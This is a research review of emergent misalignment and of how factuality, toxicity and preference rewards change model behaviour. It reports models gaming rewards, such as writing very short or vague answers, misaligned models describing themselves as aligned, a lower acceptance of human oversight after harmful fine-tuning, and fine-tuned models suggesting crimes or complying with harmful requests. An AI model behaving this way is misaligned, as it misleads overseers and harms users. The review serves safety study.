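The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested the copies with 44 prompts largely unrelated to the training. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

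Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers caused none. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, partly because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave absurd responses more often, and the researchers didn't count those.

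Fine-tuning on bad advice gives a model thousands of examples to imitate. The researchers therefore also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, because a reward is just a number and contains far less information about how a bad adviser talks. Misalignment still appeared in many of the fields, and it was stronger in a version of the model without safety training. One of these models took on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

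To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened each one. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

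Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Bad advice is typical of villains and sarcastic commentators, so training on it makes the model more likely to imitate those characters, including the other things they tend to say.

The "toxic persona" feature is named for the text that activates it, not for a score from a toxicity classifier. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, so it doesn't explain the wrong answers themselves. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Falsehood and malice therefore seem to be partly separate inside the model, even though training on one can bring out the other.

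Other evidence does connect toxic text with emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the internal changes produced by insecure code and by toxic text. The second most important direction of change for the code closely resembled the most important one for the toxic text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested the persona explanation on four open models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and personas used to evade safety training. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

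In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers in the training data were wrong, but with code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, before the behavioural test detected any misalignment. After a further 35 small training steps on correct health advice, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time, though some other bad behaviours had not fully disappeared after longer training.

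### How much misalignment depends on the questions

The size of the effect varies with the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance and 20% on other questions, which suggests that researchers had selected prompts that show the effect well. Even training on secure code degrades alignment somewhat, so the paper compares models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code instead of with the original model. Without that comparison, researchers could easily blame wrong answers in the training data for damage that any narrow training can do.

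Asking a model whether it is aligned isn't a reliable way to measure its alignment. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Of the resulting models that produced harmful outputs, some described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned.

Averaging several tests can also hide a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B with a harmful fine-tune in a preliminary run. Averaged across seven aspects of alignment, the share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 percentage points, well within the noise. But it fell by about 18 points on questions about self-interest and about 16 on questions about accepting human oversight. With roughly 25 questions per aspect, chance could easily exaggerate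 the largest of seven differences, so the researchers wrote new questions on those two topics for their main experiments.

### Factuality training and two kinds of refusal

A model can refuse a request because it doesn't know the answer or because the request is harmful. Training for factual accuracy clearly affects how a model handles questions it can't answer, and there are signs that greater truthfulness can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

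Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if a checker found nothing in the response that contradicted the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also scored 1. After training, the model declined to answer 55% of questions on PopQA, a test of facts about mostly obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it did as well as before training, so training had not erased the facts.

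They also trained the model on two other rewards and ran the same tests on all three versions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of chat responses.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
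| Overall quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |

The two factual rewards led to similar accuracy in long answers, but training on VeriScore damaged chat quality much more. The model could raise its VeriScore by making safe, general statements or adding irrelevant facts. Rewarding overall quality made long answers less accurate, because the judge's scores depended more on detail than on errors.

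Rewarding the absence of contradictions lets an invented claim pass if no retrieved document mentions the subject. This doesn't seem to have ruined the results, because the final test required claims to have support. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the model learned to write very short answers.

*TruthRL* shows even more clearly that the choice of measure affects which model looks better. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% wrongly across four benchmarks, without access to search results. Rewarding only correct answers raised these figures to 36.7% and 63.3%, and the model no longer abstained. Giving abstentions a higher reward than wrong answers led to 31.0% correct and 20.5% wrong. The model rewarded only for correct answers was therefore more accurate, but it gave about three times as many wrong answers as the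 model trained with the abstention reward.

The same pressure affects models trained to reason. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could cut refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems.

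Evidence about harmful requests is less direct. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found an internal direction associated with wrong TruthfulQA answers in Llama 3 8B and steered the model away from it. Moderate steering raised accuracy from 14.4% to 15.6%, while the success rate of AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. Stronger steering raised accuracy to 20.2% and the success rate to 27.9%. At the strongest setting, accuracy reached 26.1% and the success rate 74.8%.

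The researchers think that truthfulness and refusal share some of the same components. When they disabled 20 components that appeared to serve both, the model complied with many more harmful requests. But they had chosen those components partly because they support refusal, so this increase was expected. Strong steering might also disrupt a model generally. Their example of a more truthful response lists six crime rates that all end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests the model invented them.

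This experiment steered a finished model instead of training it on a factuality reward. The ten general tests that Chen and colleagues used don't include harmful requests, toxicity or demographic bias. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals. A convincing test would train one model for factuality and another on something unrelated for the same time, then give both the same harmful requests.

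A training signal that concerns only tone can still change how often a model refuses to answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports how many of 14,000 medical questions models declined before and after training for warmth. Refusals by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 633 to 50, but those by Mistral-small rose from 60 to 91. A side effect found in one model may therefore be absent or reversed in another.

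### Which early results still hold

The finding that SFT can make a model more toxic has held up. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training. SFT produced the largest increase in Perspective's toxicity scores, even when the prompt forbade toxic content. This training targeted reasoning rather than general helpfulness, so the similarity to Li and colleagues' result is only suggestive.

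General preferences still seem to be a poor substitute for a factual signal. Li and colleagues saw accuracy fall on TruthfulQA, and Chen and colleagues saw errors rise in long answers when the reward was a language model's rating of quality. The two studies found different kinds of error in models about two years apart, which makes the broader conclusion more believable.

The increase in agreement with stereotypes has held up less well. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, alignment greatly reduced Llama 3 70B's explicit bias, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Developers may have trained newer models specifically to reject stereotypes. The early result is probably best read as specific to one dataset and one yes-or-no test.

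Wu and colleagues' finding that rewards compete also holds, but more detailed feedback isn't always better. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one verdict on a whole response worked better than a score built from individual claims. The algorithm still received that score as one number at the end, so the experiment doesn't contradict the benefit of rewarding each sentence separately.

| Signal | Measure | Direction of change | Source |
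|---|---|---|---|
| General human preferences | Toxicity | Almost none | Li and colleagues |
| General human preferences | Agreement with stereotypes | Up | Li and colleagues |
| General human preferences | TruthfulQA accuracy | Down | Li and colleagues |
| General human preferences | Recognition of wrong actions | Up | Li and colleagues |
| Low toxicity, scored by sentence | Toxicity | Down | Wu and colleagues |
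| Relevance and completeness, without facts | Factual accuracy | Down | Wu and colleagues |
| Wrong answers in one field | Malicious or illegal suggestions | Up | Wang and colleagues |
| No contradictions with documents | Answers of "I don't know" | Up | Chen and colleagues |
| No contradictions with documents | Chat quality | Almost none | Chen and colleagues |
| Share of supported claims | Chat quality | Down | Chen and colleagues |
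| Overall quality | Errors in long answers | Up | Chen and colleagues |
| Correct answers only | Correct answers and wrong answers | Both up | *TruthRL* |
| Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning | Refusal of unanswerable problems | Down | Shi and colleagues |
| Truthfulness, by steering without a reward | Compliance with harmful requests | Up | Mahmoud and colleagues |
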